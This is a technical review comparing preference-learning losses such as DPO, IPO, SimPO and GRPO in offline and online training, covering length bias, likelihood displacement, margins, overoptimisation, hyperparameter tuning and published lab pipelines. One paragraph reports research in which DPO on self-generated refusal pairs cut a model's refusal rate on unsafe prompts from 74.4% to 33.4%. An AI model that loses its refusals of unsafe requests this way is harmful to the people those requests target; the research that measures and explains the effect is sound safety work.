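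*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) considers how coverage changes during training. With n preferences from a fixed source, the theoretical error shrinks only as √(C/n), where C now measures how well that source covers the best policy. An online learner can use its first batch to find a better policy, and sampling from that policy gives later batches better coverage of the best responses. On-policy DPO gets this improvement without any special method for exploring unusual responses.

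### Is checking easier to learn than writing?

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) notes that all of a reward model's information about what people prefer comes from the preference data, and that sampling from the policy adds none. The paper proves that reinforcement learning and DPO give the same result if reward models and policies can represent exactly the same rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

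In practice they did not. The experiments used the DPO loss throughout to train Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model had the same starting point and training data as the offline policy. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest and lowest formed a pair. GPT-4o compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones.

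| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The win rates are averages over three seeds. Switching to self-generated pairs helped the 1.4B model more than a second pass over the fixed data did. But the paper's "online DPO" is close to one pass over self-generated pairs, so the results don't show how much continual sampling adds.

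*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proposes that judging a response is often simpler than writing a good one. A reward model can then learn a simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning searches only among policies that do well under such rules. Offline training has to search among all policies, including many that fit the data by accident. Reinforcement learning's advantage should be small on tasks where judging a response is as hard as writing one.

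*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) challenges one version of this argument, which holds that a policy trained with DPO judges hard problems poorly because it must learn to write correct answers before it can recognise them. Such a policy can serve as a reward model by comparing its probabilities with the reference model's. The paper proves that it can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to write them. In its experiments, models learned to verify Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network exactly once and return to the start, without being able to produce them. The difficulty of writing answers therefore can't by itself explain why policies make poor judges. But the result also shows how a policy can do well on a preference loss without learning to write good answers, which is the pattern that Tang and colleagues observed offline.

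An explicit reward model is not always an advantage. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, reinforcement learning beat DPO when the reward model was accurate and the policy had limited capacity. DPO won when the reward model was weaker because all but its last layers were frozen.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) attributes much of the advantage of iterative training to the explicit preference model. Its method, DP3O, first trains such a model and then uses the model's probabilities as labels for offline training. This could recover part of the benefit without generating new responses, but is unlikely to recover all of it. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, the shuffled data also had labels from an explicit preference model, and training on it still performed worse than online training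 on most tasks.

### What this means for the order of losses

Most of these theories predict that online training will help, but not which loss will perform best. In the coverage example, DPO, IPO and SLiC all fail to distinguish the two policies because they depend only on Δ. Better coverage should therefore help all three, and the theory gives no reason to expect one to overtake another. The argument about checking and writing doesn't favor a particular loss either, because it concerns the reward model and the set of policies under consideration. Any loss that uses the same reward model could benefit.

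If the preference model's probabilities help because they are less noisy than one-off labels, losses that use them should improve relative to losses that only learn which response won. The evidence for this is mixed, since exact reward scores gave RPO no visible advantage over DPO in tests by Sun, Zhang and colleagues. The experiments with weakened models imply that DPO and reinforcement learning could swap ranks when a team switches to a larger policy or a worse reward model, even if the sampling stays the same.

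Only the gradient calculation gives a direct prediction about the ranking. As a team refreshes the samples and the reference more often, DPO, IPO, SLiC and two-sample GRPO should perform more similarly, and small differences in noise or tuning may decide which ranks first. The results of Liu and colleagues partly fit this prediction, since online DPO and two-sample GRPO reached similar length-controlled win rates, though not similar raw win rates. KTO should also have matched DPO, but it still scored lower. That gap is within the noise, and KTO's baseline estimate may also keep it away from the point where the losses agree.

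Length normalisation still affects every SimPO and ORPO update in online training, so any offline lead they have over this group could persist, disappear or reverse. A near-tie between DPO and IPO online would not show that SimPO had lost its lead.

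## What makes two methods change places?

The gradient calculation explains why some losses become more alike online, but not why one should overtake another. Several differences between offline and online training could change the ranking: labellers that prefer long answers, probability that shifts to responses outside the data, target margins that stop fitting the pairs, a policy that moves further from its starting point, and settings tuned on the wrong kind of data. Researchers have shown that each of these affects results on fixed data or in a single pass over self-generated pairs. Most of their experiments don't test fully online training, so predictions about it are still largely conjecture.

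### Labellers that prefer long answers

DPO's h(y) sums the change in log-probability over every token, so the same small change per token adds up to more in a longer response. For example, a labeller who likes long answers might typically choose a 400-token response over a 200-token one. If the model halves its chance of stopping at each token, from 0.4% to 0.2%, each token before the end gains about 0.002 in log-probability, which adds 0.8 to the chosen response and 0.4 to the rejected one. The log-probability of the ending falls by the same amount in both, so DPO's gap widens by 0.4. The model has learned nothing about quality, but its average answer has doubled from 250 tokens to 500.

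SimPO divides by length, so its gap widens by only 0.0017. With a beta of 0.1 for DPO and a scale factor of 2.5 for SimPO, the scaled gap widens by 0.04 in DPO's loss and 0.004 in SimPO's. Length-normalised losses should therefore have an advantage offline when the chosen responses are longer. If the reward corrects for length, short and long responses win about equally often, so the effect roughly cancels across the dataset and the advantage should disappear.

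Meng and colleagues came close to testing this when they added length normalisation to DPO. The change helped on UltraFeedback's length-biased pairs but hurt on self-generated pairs whose responses were similar in length. They also tested R-DPO, which keeps DPO's summed log-probabilities but adds a correction for the length difference in each pair. On AlpacaEval 2, R-DPO beat DPO by 2.3 points on Mistral with UltraFeedback pairs. In the other four combinations of model and data, the two methods were within 0.8 points.

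Removing length normalisation from SimPO lowered its score in both Mistral settings, by 9.6 points on the UltraFeedback pairs and 13.0 on the self-generated ones. SimPO probably needs normalisation because it has no reference model. DPO compares each response with the reference, which already removes part of the length effect. On held-out responses, the rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for ordinary SimPO. SimPO's lead over DPO on Mistral fell only from 6.4 points with the UltraFeedback pairs to 5.3 with the self-generated ones. Length bias in the labels can therefore explain why normalisation stopped helping DPO, but it explains little of SimPO's lead.

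Correcting for length changes overoptimisation but does not remove it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. DPO with a length correction had higher length-corrected win rates, but it did worse than ordinary DPO over part of the KL range, and both versions eventually deteriorated. Length also explained more of the learned reward in smaller models and in models that stayed closer to the reference model. Offline comparisons on small models may therefore overstate the value of length normalisation.

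Online training creates a feedback loop in which the longer answers from one round become the candidates in the next. Length-normalised losses should have an advantage here when the labeller is biased towards longer answers. But in the multi-round experiments by Shen and colleagues, answers from SimPO, which uses a length-normalised loss, grew longer than those from the other methods, so normalisation does not reliably prevent length growth.

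### Probability that escapes to other responses

A pairwise loss falls whenever the gap between the chosen and rejected responses widens, even if both become less likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports this on test data, where the average log-probability of both responses fell after DPO. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's probability. This does no harm if the probability moves to an equally good response, but the probability can also move to a response with the opposite meaning.

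Training with DPO can make the preferred answer less likely. One set of experiments trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became more likely.

A simplified version of their analysis shows how this happens. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers and gives higher probability to words whose numbers match its internal state. Suppose the first number stands for agreement and the second for how common the word is, with No at (−1, 0), Never at (−1, −1) and Yes at (1, 1). The two training words, No and Never, are equally negative and differ only in how common they are, so the difference between them is (0, 1). If training moves the internal state only in that direction, the probabilities change as follows.

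| Distance moved | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 72.2% | 3.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 | 51.5% | 0.9% | 47.6% |

"No" becomes ever more likely relative to "Never", so the loss keeps improving while "Yes" gains most of the probability.

The theory implies that displacement is greater when the chosen and rejected responses in a pair are more similar. To test this, Razin and colleagues measured similarity between the model's hidden embeddings of the two responses, using a score called CHES, and trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. Pairs with higher scores reduced the probability of the chosen responses more, while pairs with low scores increased it. Overlap in wording did not predict the effect. IPO gave similar results, so displacement does not obviously favour IPO over DPO.

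Training a model with DPO on its own responses can also make it less safe. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts and marked refusals as better. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and PairRM picked the better one. After DPO on these pairs, the model's refusal rate on the same prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training's only goal was to make it refuse. Adding a fine-tuning term, which directly raises the likelihood of the chosen response, prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate further than the fine-tuning term did. The refusal rate also did not drop when the pairs were human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models.

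Self-generated pairs can therefore make displacement worse, because samples from one model tend to be alike. Repeated sampling during training reduces displacement. In the example above, once the probability of "Yes" reaches 47.6%, about half of all pairs of fresh samples contain one "No" and one "Yes". If the labeller prefers "No", training on these pairs lowers the probability of "Yes" again. Razin and colleagues generated their pairs once, before training, so their experiments did not include this correction.

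Fresh rejected responses may also reduce what *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of one token, the scores of the others rise in proportion to their current probabilities. If the rejected token had a probability of 0.1% and the most likely token had 90%, the most likely token gets nearly all of the increase, and the chosen response often becomes less likely. The paper argues that on-policy training weakens this effect because the model assigns higher probabilities to its own rejected responses. For offline training, it proposes making the rejected responses more likely before DPO begins.

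Spillover between pairs may also cause two methods to change places. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a DPO step on one pair also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the chosen one. Across a dataset, updates for related pairs interfere with each other, which can lower the probability of a chosen response even if the update on its own pair raises it.

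Changing the loss can limit the fall in the probability of chosen responses without new data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) compared DPO with a variant, SquaredPO, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first pass over the data, 99.99% fell further in the second pass under DPO, compared with 10.91% under SquaredPO. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) combined length-normalised DPO with a fine-tuning term. The learned reward of the chosen responses stayed between −0.072 and +0.052, while the reward of the rejected responses fell to −14.2. The paper did not test the loss without the fine-tuning term, so its results don't show how much the term contributed.

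Preventing all displacement is not necessarily desirable. If fine-tuning has already taught the reference model to write the chosen responses, almost any movement away from the reference makes them less likely on average. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates initially rose while the chosen responses lost probability, and fell only later. When Meng and colleagues added a fine-tuning term to SimPO, the AlpacaEval 2 score dropped from 53.7% to 41.4%, but GSM8K accuracy rose from 55.7% to 64.1%.

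If the fine-tuning term mainly repairs damage from old data, losses that include one should lose their advantage on fresh data. The GSM8K scores from the same study give a rough test, because ORPO and SLiC-HF include a fine-tuning term and the other three losses do not.

| Setting | Before training | ORPO | SLiC-HF | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, UltraFeedback pairs | 28.1% | 42.2% | 33.7% | 21.8% | 27.1% | 22.2% |
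| Mistral, own responses | 40.5% | 36.9% | 39.7% | 40.3% | 39.4% | 35.3% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback pairs | 46.3% | 50.0% | 48.8% | 38.7% | 22.7% | 31.5% |
| Llama, own responses, PairRM | 68.7% | 64.6% | 66.6% | 49.8% | 58.2% | 50.7% |
| Llama, own responses, ArmoRM | 68.7% | 66.7% | 68.2% | 54.5% | 56.3% | 55.7% |

The prediction holds on Mistral, where ORPO goes from 20 points ahead of DPO to 3 points behind, but fails on Llama, where ORPO's lead grows from 11 points to 15 under PairRM. The starting models differ between the first and second row of each pair, and GSM8K measures how much mathematics a model forgets, which is only indirectly related to displacement. A single pass over self-generated data doesn't always remove the benefit of a fine-tuning term, but these results don't show whether continual sampling removes it.

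### Margins that no longer fit

IPO and SimPO both set a fixed target for the gap between two responses, but IPO's target of 1/(2β) applies to the whole response, while SimPO's target of γ/s applies to the average token. Suppose two 300-token responses differ in only 10 tokens, and the model gives the other 290 the same probability in both. At a beta of 0.1, IPO's target is 5, or 0.5 per differing token, so the ratio of each token's probability to its counterpart's has to be about 1.6 times what it was under the reference model. SimPO's tuned target of 0.56 for Llama Instruct gives a total of 0.56 × 300 = 168, or 16.8 per differing token, so each of those tokens would have to be about 20 million times as likely as its counterpart.

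SimPO's target margin is not a hard constraint, but pairs that fall short of it keep a large weight in training. With a margin γ of 1.4 and a scale s of 2.5, a pair with no gap in average log-probability per token has a weight of 0.80, while a pair with a gap of 1.5 has a weight of 0.09. Near-identical responses therefore get about nine times the weight of well-separated ones, although the labeller is least reliable on them. A fixed margin should help on varied offline pairs but help less, or even do harm, when both responses come from the same model.

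Meng and colleagues tuned SimPO separately in each setting, so their choices show whether smaller margins suit self-generated pairs.

| Setting | Target gap γ/s | Learning rate (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, UltraFeedback pairs | 0.80 | 3 |
| Mistral, own responses, PairRM | 0.12 | 5 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback pairs | 0.50 | 6 |
| Llama, own responses, PairRM | 0.56 | 10 |
| Llama, own responses, ArmoRM | 0.30 | 10 |

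The best margin shrank sharply on Mistral. On Llama, it grew slightly with PairRM labels but shrank with ArmoRM labels. Removing the margin on Mistral lowered SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.7 points with the UltraFeedback pairs but by only 1.2 with the model's own responses. Adding a margin to DPO made almost no difference with the UltraFeedback pairs but lowered the score by 3.8 points with the model's own responses. These Mistral results fit the prediction. Larger margins also lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses, so an unsuitable margin can add to likelihood displacement.

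A margin that adapts to each pair should avoid the problem. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, point out that length-normalised DPO, which they call LN-DPO, works like SimPO with a margin of this kind:

−log σ(s(a(y⁺) − a(y⁻)) − s(a₀(y⁺) − a₀(y⁻)))

where a₀ is the average log-probability under the reference model. When the reference finds both responses about equally likely, the margin is close to zero. LN-DPO should therefore overtake SimPO on self-generated pairs if fixed margins are a serious handicap there. In the Mistral experiments by Meng and colleagues, the opposite happened. The two methods were almost level on UltraFeedback pairs, at 21.0% for LN-DPO and 21.5% for SimPO, but LN-DPO was 10.4 points behind on the model's own responses. Margin mismatch may still matter, but something else outweighed it here.

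DPO has no fixed target, but the reference model makes some pairs much harder to reorder than others. Chen, Malladi and colleagues proved that if the rejected response's log-probability under the reference model is higher than the chosen response's by c, DPO ranks the pair correctly only once its loss on that pair is no more than −log σ(βc). Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. At a beta of 0.1, a gap of 3 requires a loss of at most 0.55, while a gap of 100 requires one below 0.00005. When they trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the time the validation loss was lowest. Self-generated pairs usually have much smaller gaps, so they should be easier for DPO to reorder.

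Calandriello and colleagues showed that with fresh sampling, IPO's squared term acts on average as a KL penalty, so the fixed target gap constrains each pair less. IPO gained the most from online training in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, but its offline settings may have held it back.

### How far the policy has moved

Two methods can also change places because one of them deteriorates sooner. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of beta each. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the policies moved further from the reference model, win rates first rose and then fell for all three losses. When beta was low, and so constrained the policy only weakly to stay near the reference, the best model often appeared after only a quarter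 of the training data.

This is over-optimisation without a separate reward model. The researchers fitted it with a formula from earlier work on reward models:

quality = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants that they estimated from the results. The fit had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself, but a quadratic in d did about as well. The simpler form d(a − bd) is therefore good enough to show how a ranking can reverse. Suppose method A has a = 1.2 and b = 0.20, and method B has a = 1.0 and b = 0.12.

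| d | KL divergence | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.60 | 1.52 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.80 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.60 | 2.08 |
| 5 | 25 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

A learns faster and leads at d = 2, by 1.60 to 1.52, but B improves more after that and leads at d = 4, by 2.08 to 1.60. A would therefore rank first in a short offline run that stops at d = 2, and B would rank first in a long online run that reaches d = 4, even if the source of the responses made no difference.

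Online training may also change the curves. They cross where d equals the difference in a divided by the difference in b, which is 0.2/0.08 = 2.5. If fresh data halved both values of b, the crossing would move to d = 5, and A would still lead at d = 4. More movement makes a reversal more likely, but slower deterioration moves the crossing to a larger d, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

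IPO is the natural candidate for method B. Rafailov and colleagues found that it stayed closer to the reference than DPO and SLiC at the same beta and was less prone to over-optimisation, showing little or none at 6.9 billion parameters. This suggests that IPO should rise in the rankings during long online runs, but the evidence conflicts. Calandriello and colleagues found that IPO beat DPO online with a fixed reference, while Wu, Sun and colleagues found that it came last after three rounds with a refreshed reference. Refreshing the reference lets the policy move further from its starting point, so it can cancel IPO's restraint.

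Tang and colleagues found that online IPO policies did better than offline ones at equal KL divergence, but also eventually deteriorated. However, they plotted performance against KL divergence only for IPO, while Rafailov and colleagues plotted it for three losses, all trained offline. Curves for at least two losses in both settings would show whether the crossing point moves between offline and online training.

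The source of the data can affect how far DPO moves along its curve, even at the same beta. Chen, He and colleagues proved that, for small changes, drawing more of the data from responses the model already favours concentrates DPO's solution more on a few responses, while more even sampling spreads the probability out. Switching to self-generated data could therefore move DPO further along its curve without any change in its settings.

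Training statistics are little help in predicting the turning point. Rafailov and colleagues found no useful relationship between a model's win rate and its loss, or between its win rate and how accurately its learned reward ranked the pairs. IPO seemed to be a partial exception, but only because larger models did better on both measures. A team that compares loss functions online therefore has to test the models' responses at several points during training.

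### Settings chosen on the wrong data

Different settings can reverse the ranking of two methods even if their losses alone would not. Meng and colleagues varied SimPO's learning rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured chat quality, mathematics (GSM8K) and general knowledge (MMLU). Their GSM8K scores aren't comparable with those above because the test format was different.

| Learning rate (× 10⁻⁷) | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
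|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 5 | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| 10 | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

Tuned DPO scored 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2 with ArmoRM labels. SimPO beat it by 5.5 points at the highest learning rate but trailed it by 3.6 points at half that rate. On Gemma 2 9B, however, SimPO scored between 71.0% and 72.4% at three learning rates, with hardly any loss in math performance, so sensitivity to learning rate on one model is a poor guide to sensitivity on another.

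Most papers compare only the best run of each method. Ahrabian and colleagues compared runs across the whole range of settings, using about 86,000 GPU-hours to train Phi-3 Medium on a safety dataset and test it on prompts from a different one. A separate reward model scored the responses. With the best settings, DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO were close, and DPO won 47.5% of its comparisons with SimPO. At the 75th percentile of settings, DPO won only 44.3%, and many DPO runs failed to improve on the SFT model. SimPO had more chances of a lucky best run, because it had 24 combinations of its own two settings against five values of beta for DPO, but this does not explain why DPO fell further behind at the 75th percentile.

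An online run costs more, so a team can usually try fewer settings. Losses that work under many settings, such as SimPO and LN-DPO in this experiment, should therefore move up the ranking relative to losses that need careful tuning. This prediction assumes that they work under as wide a range of settings online, which the experiment did not test. If the pairs become more alike, LN-DPO is the safer choice of the two because it has no fixed margin.

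The best loss can also depend on how the training responses were generated, even when training stays offline. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) compared several losses on mathematics data generated with different strategies. SimPO did best with most strategies, and with one called DTS it beat the other methods at every setting tried. But with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many partial solutions before choosing one, ORPO did best, scoring 79.0% on GSM8K and 50.8% on MATH.

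It is unclear whether beta should be raised or lowered online. *ξ-DPO* (2026) cites evidence that a smaller beta suits pairs of similar quality and a larger one suits pairs that are far apart. Self-generated pairs are often similar, which suggests a smaller beta online. But in the QRPO tests by Matrenok and colleagues, self-generated responses beat a stronger model's only at the larger of two betas. QRPO doesn't compare pairs, so each finding may be right for its own loss. Refreshing the reference between rounds also weakens the pull towards the starting model, which is a reason to raise beta.

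Some methods don't use a single fixed beta. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes β-DPO, which adjusts beta to the quality of the pairs and filters out outliers, and ε-DPO, which adjusts beta for each example. These methods might transfer better to online pipelines, because the pairs there keep changing as the model improves.

To separate tuning from the other causes, a team could tune two losses offline and again online, then train both online with each set of settings. If their offline ranking reverses only with the settings tuned offline, the reversal comes from tuning rather than the losses themselves.

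## What do leading laboratories run, and where do preference losses fit in?

In 2024, Meta aligned Llama 3 with several rounds of DPO. The newest reports from DeepSeek and NVIDIA instead describe policy-gradient training followed by distillation, in which a model learns from the predictions of other models. None of the main stages they list uses a preference loss. DPO is still common in smaller and fully open projects, mostly as preparation for reinforcement learning. A developer who prepares a model this way needs the preference loss that gives the best model after reinforcement learning, which may not be the one that scores best before it.

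### Reinforcement learning followed by distillation

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek first trains a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics or coding. Each specialist goes through supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO on its own responses. Rules or test cases score the answers that are easy to check. For the rest, DeepSeek replaces the usual reward model with the policy itself, which judges responses against a rubric. Reinforcement learning improves the policy's judging along with its answers.

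DeepSeek then merges the specialists through on-policy distillation. The final model (the student) writes responses, and more than ten specialists act as its teachers. The loss is a weighted sum of KL divergences:

Σ wᵢ · KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

where πᵢ is teacher i and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 50%. If a teacher gives that token 90%, the log-ratio log(πᵢ/π) is +0.59 and the token should become more likely. If the teacher gives it 5%, the log-ratio is −2.30 and the token should become less likely. Like online DPO, this method trains the model on its own fresh responses, but it needs no preference pairs and gives separate feedback on every token. In DeepSeek's pipeline it replaced a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks.

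*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) keeps the same sequence of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation. DeepSeek credits better data and training environments with "essentially all of the observed gains", but it deliberately left the algorithms unchanged, so the gains had to come from elsewhere. The result shows how much can be gained from better data but provides little evidence about what a different loss might have added.

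NVIDIA has moved in a similar direction. In 2024 it used RPO, a preference loss that uses reward scores, for Nemotron-4 340B. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning in many environments at once, and RLHF. The overview *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) names GRPO as the reinforcement learning algorithm, with a correction for differences between the copy of the model that generates responses and the copy being trained. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) adds a separate stage for software engineering, where responses take much longer to generate, and ends with RLHF to improve instruction following and conversation.

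Distillation came next. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a student model that learns from several specialised teachers over repeated rounds. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), distillation follows reinforcement learning. One training mixture gives an alignment teacher a 30% share, three teachers for images and video 20% each, and a "self-anchor" the remaining 10%. NVIDIA found that scores on some benchmarks peaked within a few steps and then declined, so the stopping point for distillation also needs to be chosen carefully. The training software for Zhipu AI's *GLM-5* (2026) supports the same combination of reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation.

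JetBrains uses a simpler recipe for its coding model Mellum 2. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), it goes straight from supervised fine-tuning to a variant of GRPO. A program can check the answer to every training prompt, so JetBrains did not need a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". Most papers on preference losses test their methods on chat, where few open-ended requests have answers that a program can check.

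### Pipelines that still use DPO

The Allen Institute for AI documents its pipeline in unusual detail in *Olmo 3* (2025). It trains Think models, which write long reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models, which answer directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a modified form of GRPO.

For the Think models, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one, with no judge comparing them. This approach is based on delta learning, the idea that a clear difference in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of either response. In a test on a 7B model, further supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The data is fixed in the strictest sense, since the model being trained wrote neither response.

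*Thomson* (2026) describes a project that adapts existing models to legal and news research, using two DPO stages before reinforcement learning. In the first stage, several models, including the one being trained, answer questions based on expert-written documents, and a judge that can read the source document picks the chosen and rejected answers. The second stage covers single steps in longer research tasks, such as planning, searching or summarising evidence. Several models continue from the same point, so the two responses in a pair differ only in the decision the developers want to improve.

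The reinforcement learning stage then uses GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips the length-normalized probability ratio of the whole response instead of each token's ratio. The responses can come from a policy up to five versions old, so even this stage is slightly off-policy.

Two other projects use preference training for particular languages. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), a family of Hebrew models, uses both DPO and GRPO. In *Command A* (2025), Cohere applies offline preference tuning to its multilingual model after supervised fine-tuning. The preference pairs include human judgements and synthetic data made by machine translation or by picking the best of several samples.

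The Allen Institute's earlier pipeline, *Tulu 3* (2024), used length-normalised DPO followed by PPO with automatic checks. To build the preference pairs, a language model judged responses from a varied pool of models. The table compares *Tulu 3* with the newer pipelines.

| Pipeline | Who writes the responses | What labels or scores them | Preference loss | Rounds of preference training | Policy-gradient training |
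|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | The model in training | Checkers and a rubric-guided judge, then teachers | None | – | GRPO, before distillation |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | The model in training | Automatic checks, then teachers | None listed | – | Yes, before distillation |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | The model in training | Automatic checks, then RLHF | None listed | – | Three stages |
| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | The model in training | Automatic checks | None | – | GRPO variant |
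| *Thomson* | Several models, partly the one in training | Judges, a rule, or the identity of the stronger model | DPO with a fine-tuning term | Two, on different fixed data | GSPO, after DPO |
| *Olmo 3* Think | One strong and one weak model | The identity of the stronger model | DPO | One | Modified GRPO, after DPO |
| *Olmo 3* Instruct | Several models | The identity of the stronger model, or GPT-4.1 | DPO | One | Modified GRPO, after DPO |
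| *Tulu 3* | A pool of models | A language model | Length-normalised DPO | One | PPO, after DPO |

The table omits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind because they have not published comparable recipes for their current flagship models. All three have said they use reinforcement learning in training, but they withhold the exact losses, the number of rounds and the experiments behind those choices. Guo and colleagues compared online preference losses at Google DeepMind, and OpenAI researchers introduced PPO, but neither paper shows how the companies train their products today. The three laboratories therefore can't count as evidence for or against preference losses.

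### Comparing losses inside a pipeline

*Tulu 3* compared several preference losses while developing its final recipe. Only length-normalised DPO, which averages the log-ratio h(y) over a response's tokens, improved on the starting checkpoint. Ordinary DPO and SimPO did not. This conflicts with Meng and colleagues, who found SimPO best overall in all their settings.

The values of beta in this loss can look misleadingly large. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, used the Tülu 3 loss for models including Apertus and SmolLM3, mostly with a beta of 5. Because the loss averages the log-ratio over tokens, a beta of 5 on a 300-token response is equivalent to multiplying the summed log-ratio by 5/300, or about 0.017. The pull towards the reference model is therefore weaker than in ordinary DPO with a beta of 0.1.

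The Tülu 3 team also trained with PPO against a reward model, trying several settings for the KL penalty and the learning-rate warm-up. PPO's average scores were only slightly below DPO's. The team describes the comparison as largely untuned and thinks more tuning or compute could have improved PPO. A PPO run took about 28 hours on two nodes, against 4 hours on one node for DPO, or 14 times as many node-hours. DPO's place in the final recipe therefore partly reflects its lower compute use. The team kept PPO mainly for tasks with checkable answers.

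*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares DPO with SimPO, using the same Tülu 3 SFT model and preference pairs for both. The chosen responses came from a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, and the rejected responses came from one with 1.5 billion.

| Benchmark | Before training | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.2 | 36.1 | 28.4 |
| MATH | 31.2 | 42.6 | 40.6 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 83.4 | 81.8 |
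| HumanEval (coding) | 86.2 | 84.4 | 86.0 |
| Average of 11 benchmarks | 57.2 | 63.4 | 62.4 |

Most of DPO's 1-point lead comes from AlpacaEval 2. Its average lead on the other ten benchmarks is only about 0.3 points. Yet SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in every setting that Meng and colleagues tried. SimPO's advantage on that benchmark evidently depends on the preference pairs or the starting model, even when all the training is offline.

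Changing the pairs made a bigger difference than changing the loss. While developing the Instruct model, the Olmo team tried several preference datasets on the same 7B checkpoint, which averaged 51.9. The team expected newer response models and a better judge to beat its previous dataset, but training on the new pairs raised the average to 55.4, compared with 55.5 for the old ones. Almost all the new responses were good, so the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed. Adding weak models to the pool and always using the worst response as the rejected one raised the score to 57.4. Combining these pairs with delta-learning pairs raised it to 60.4.

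This result weakens the case for improving DPO just by moving to self-generated data. Two responses from the same model also tend to be alike, so self-generated pairs may offer less contrast. The Olmo approach avoids this problem by using responses from very different models.

Even with the loss fixed, a ranking of data mixtures on a small model can fail to hold on a large one. To save compute, the Thomson team used a smaller model to search for the best proportions of its preference datasets. The mixture that worked best on the smaller model would have done worse on the target model than the hand-picked one. After more searching at full size, the team found a mixture with a combined score of 0.70, compared with 0.20 for the hand-picked mixture.

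### Which score should a developer look at?

The right ranking of preference losses depends on what happens after preference training. In Tülu 3, DPO was the main alignment step. Subsequent reinforcement learning raised the average score only from 64.4 to 64.8 at 8B and from 75.9 to 76.0 at 70B, so the scores after DPO were close to the final ones. An ordinary offline ranking is a reasonable guide there, provided the benchmarks measure what the developer wants.

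A preference loss used as a final polish has to improve a particular behaviour without damaging the rest of the model. The Thomson team set a similar goal for a separate DPO step that changes how the model handles politically contested topics. Experts edited some of the model's responses to follow a written set of principles, and other models rewrote more of them to follow the same principles. The revised version became the chosen response and the original became the rejected one. The team tried different settings and both ordinary and length-normalised DPO, then picked the run with the best alignment score among those that kept general capability. Under this kind of rule, the SimPO run with the highest AlpacaEval 2 score on Llama in the experiments by Meng and colleagues could easily be ruled out, because its GSM8K score fell by 13 points.

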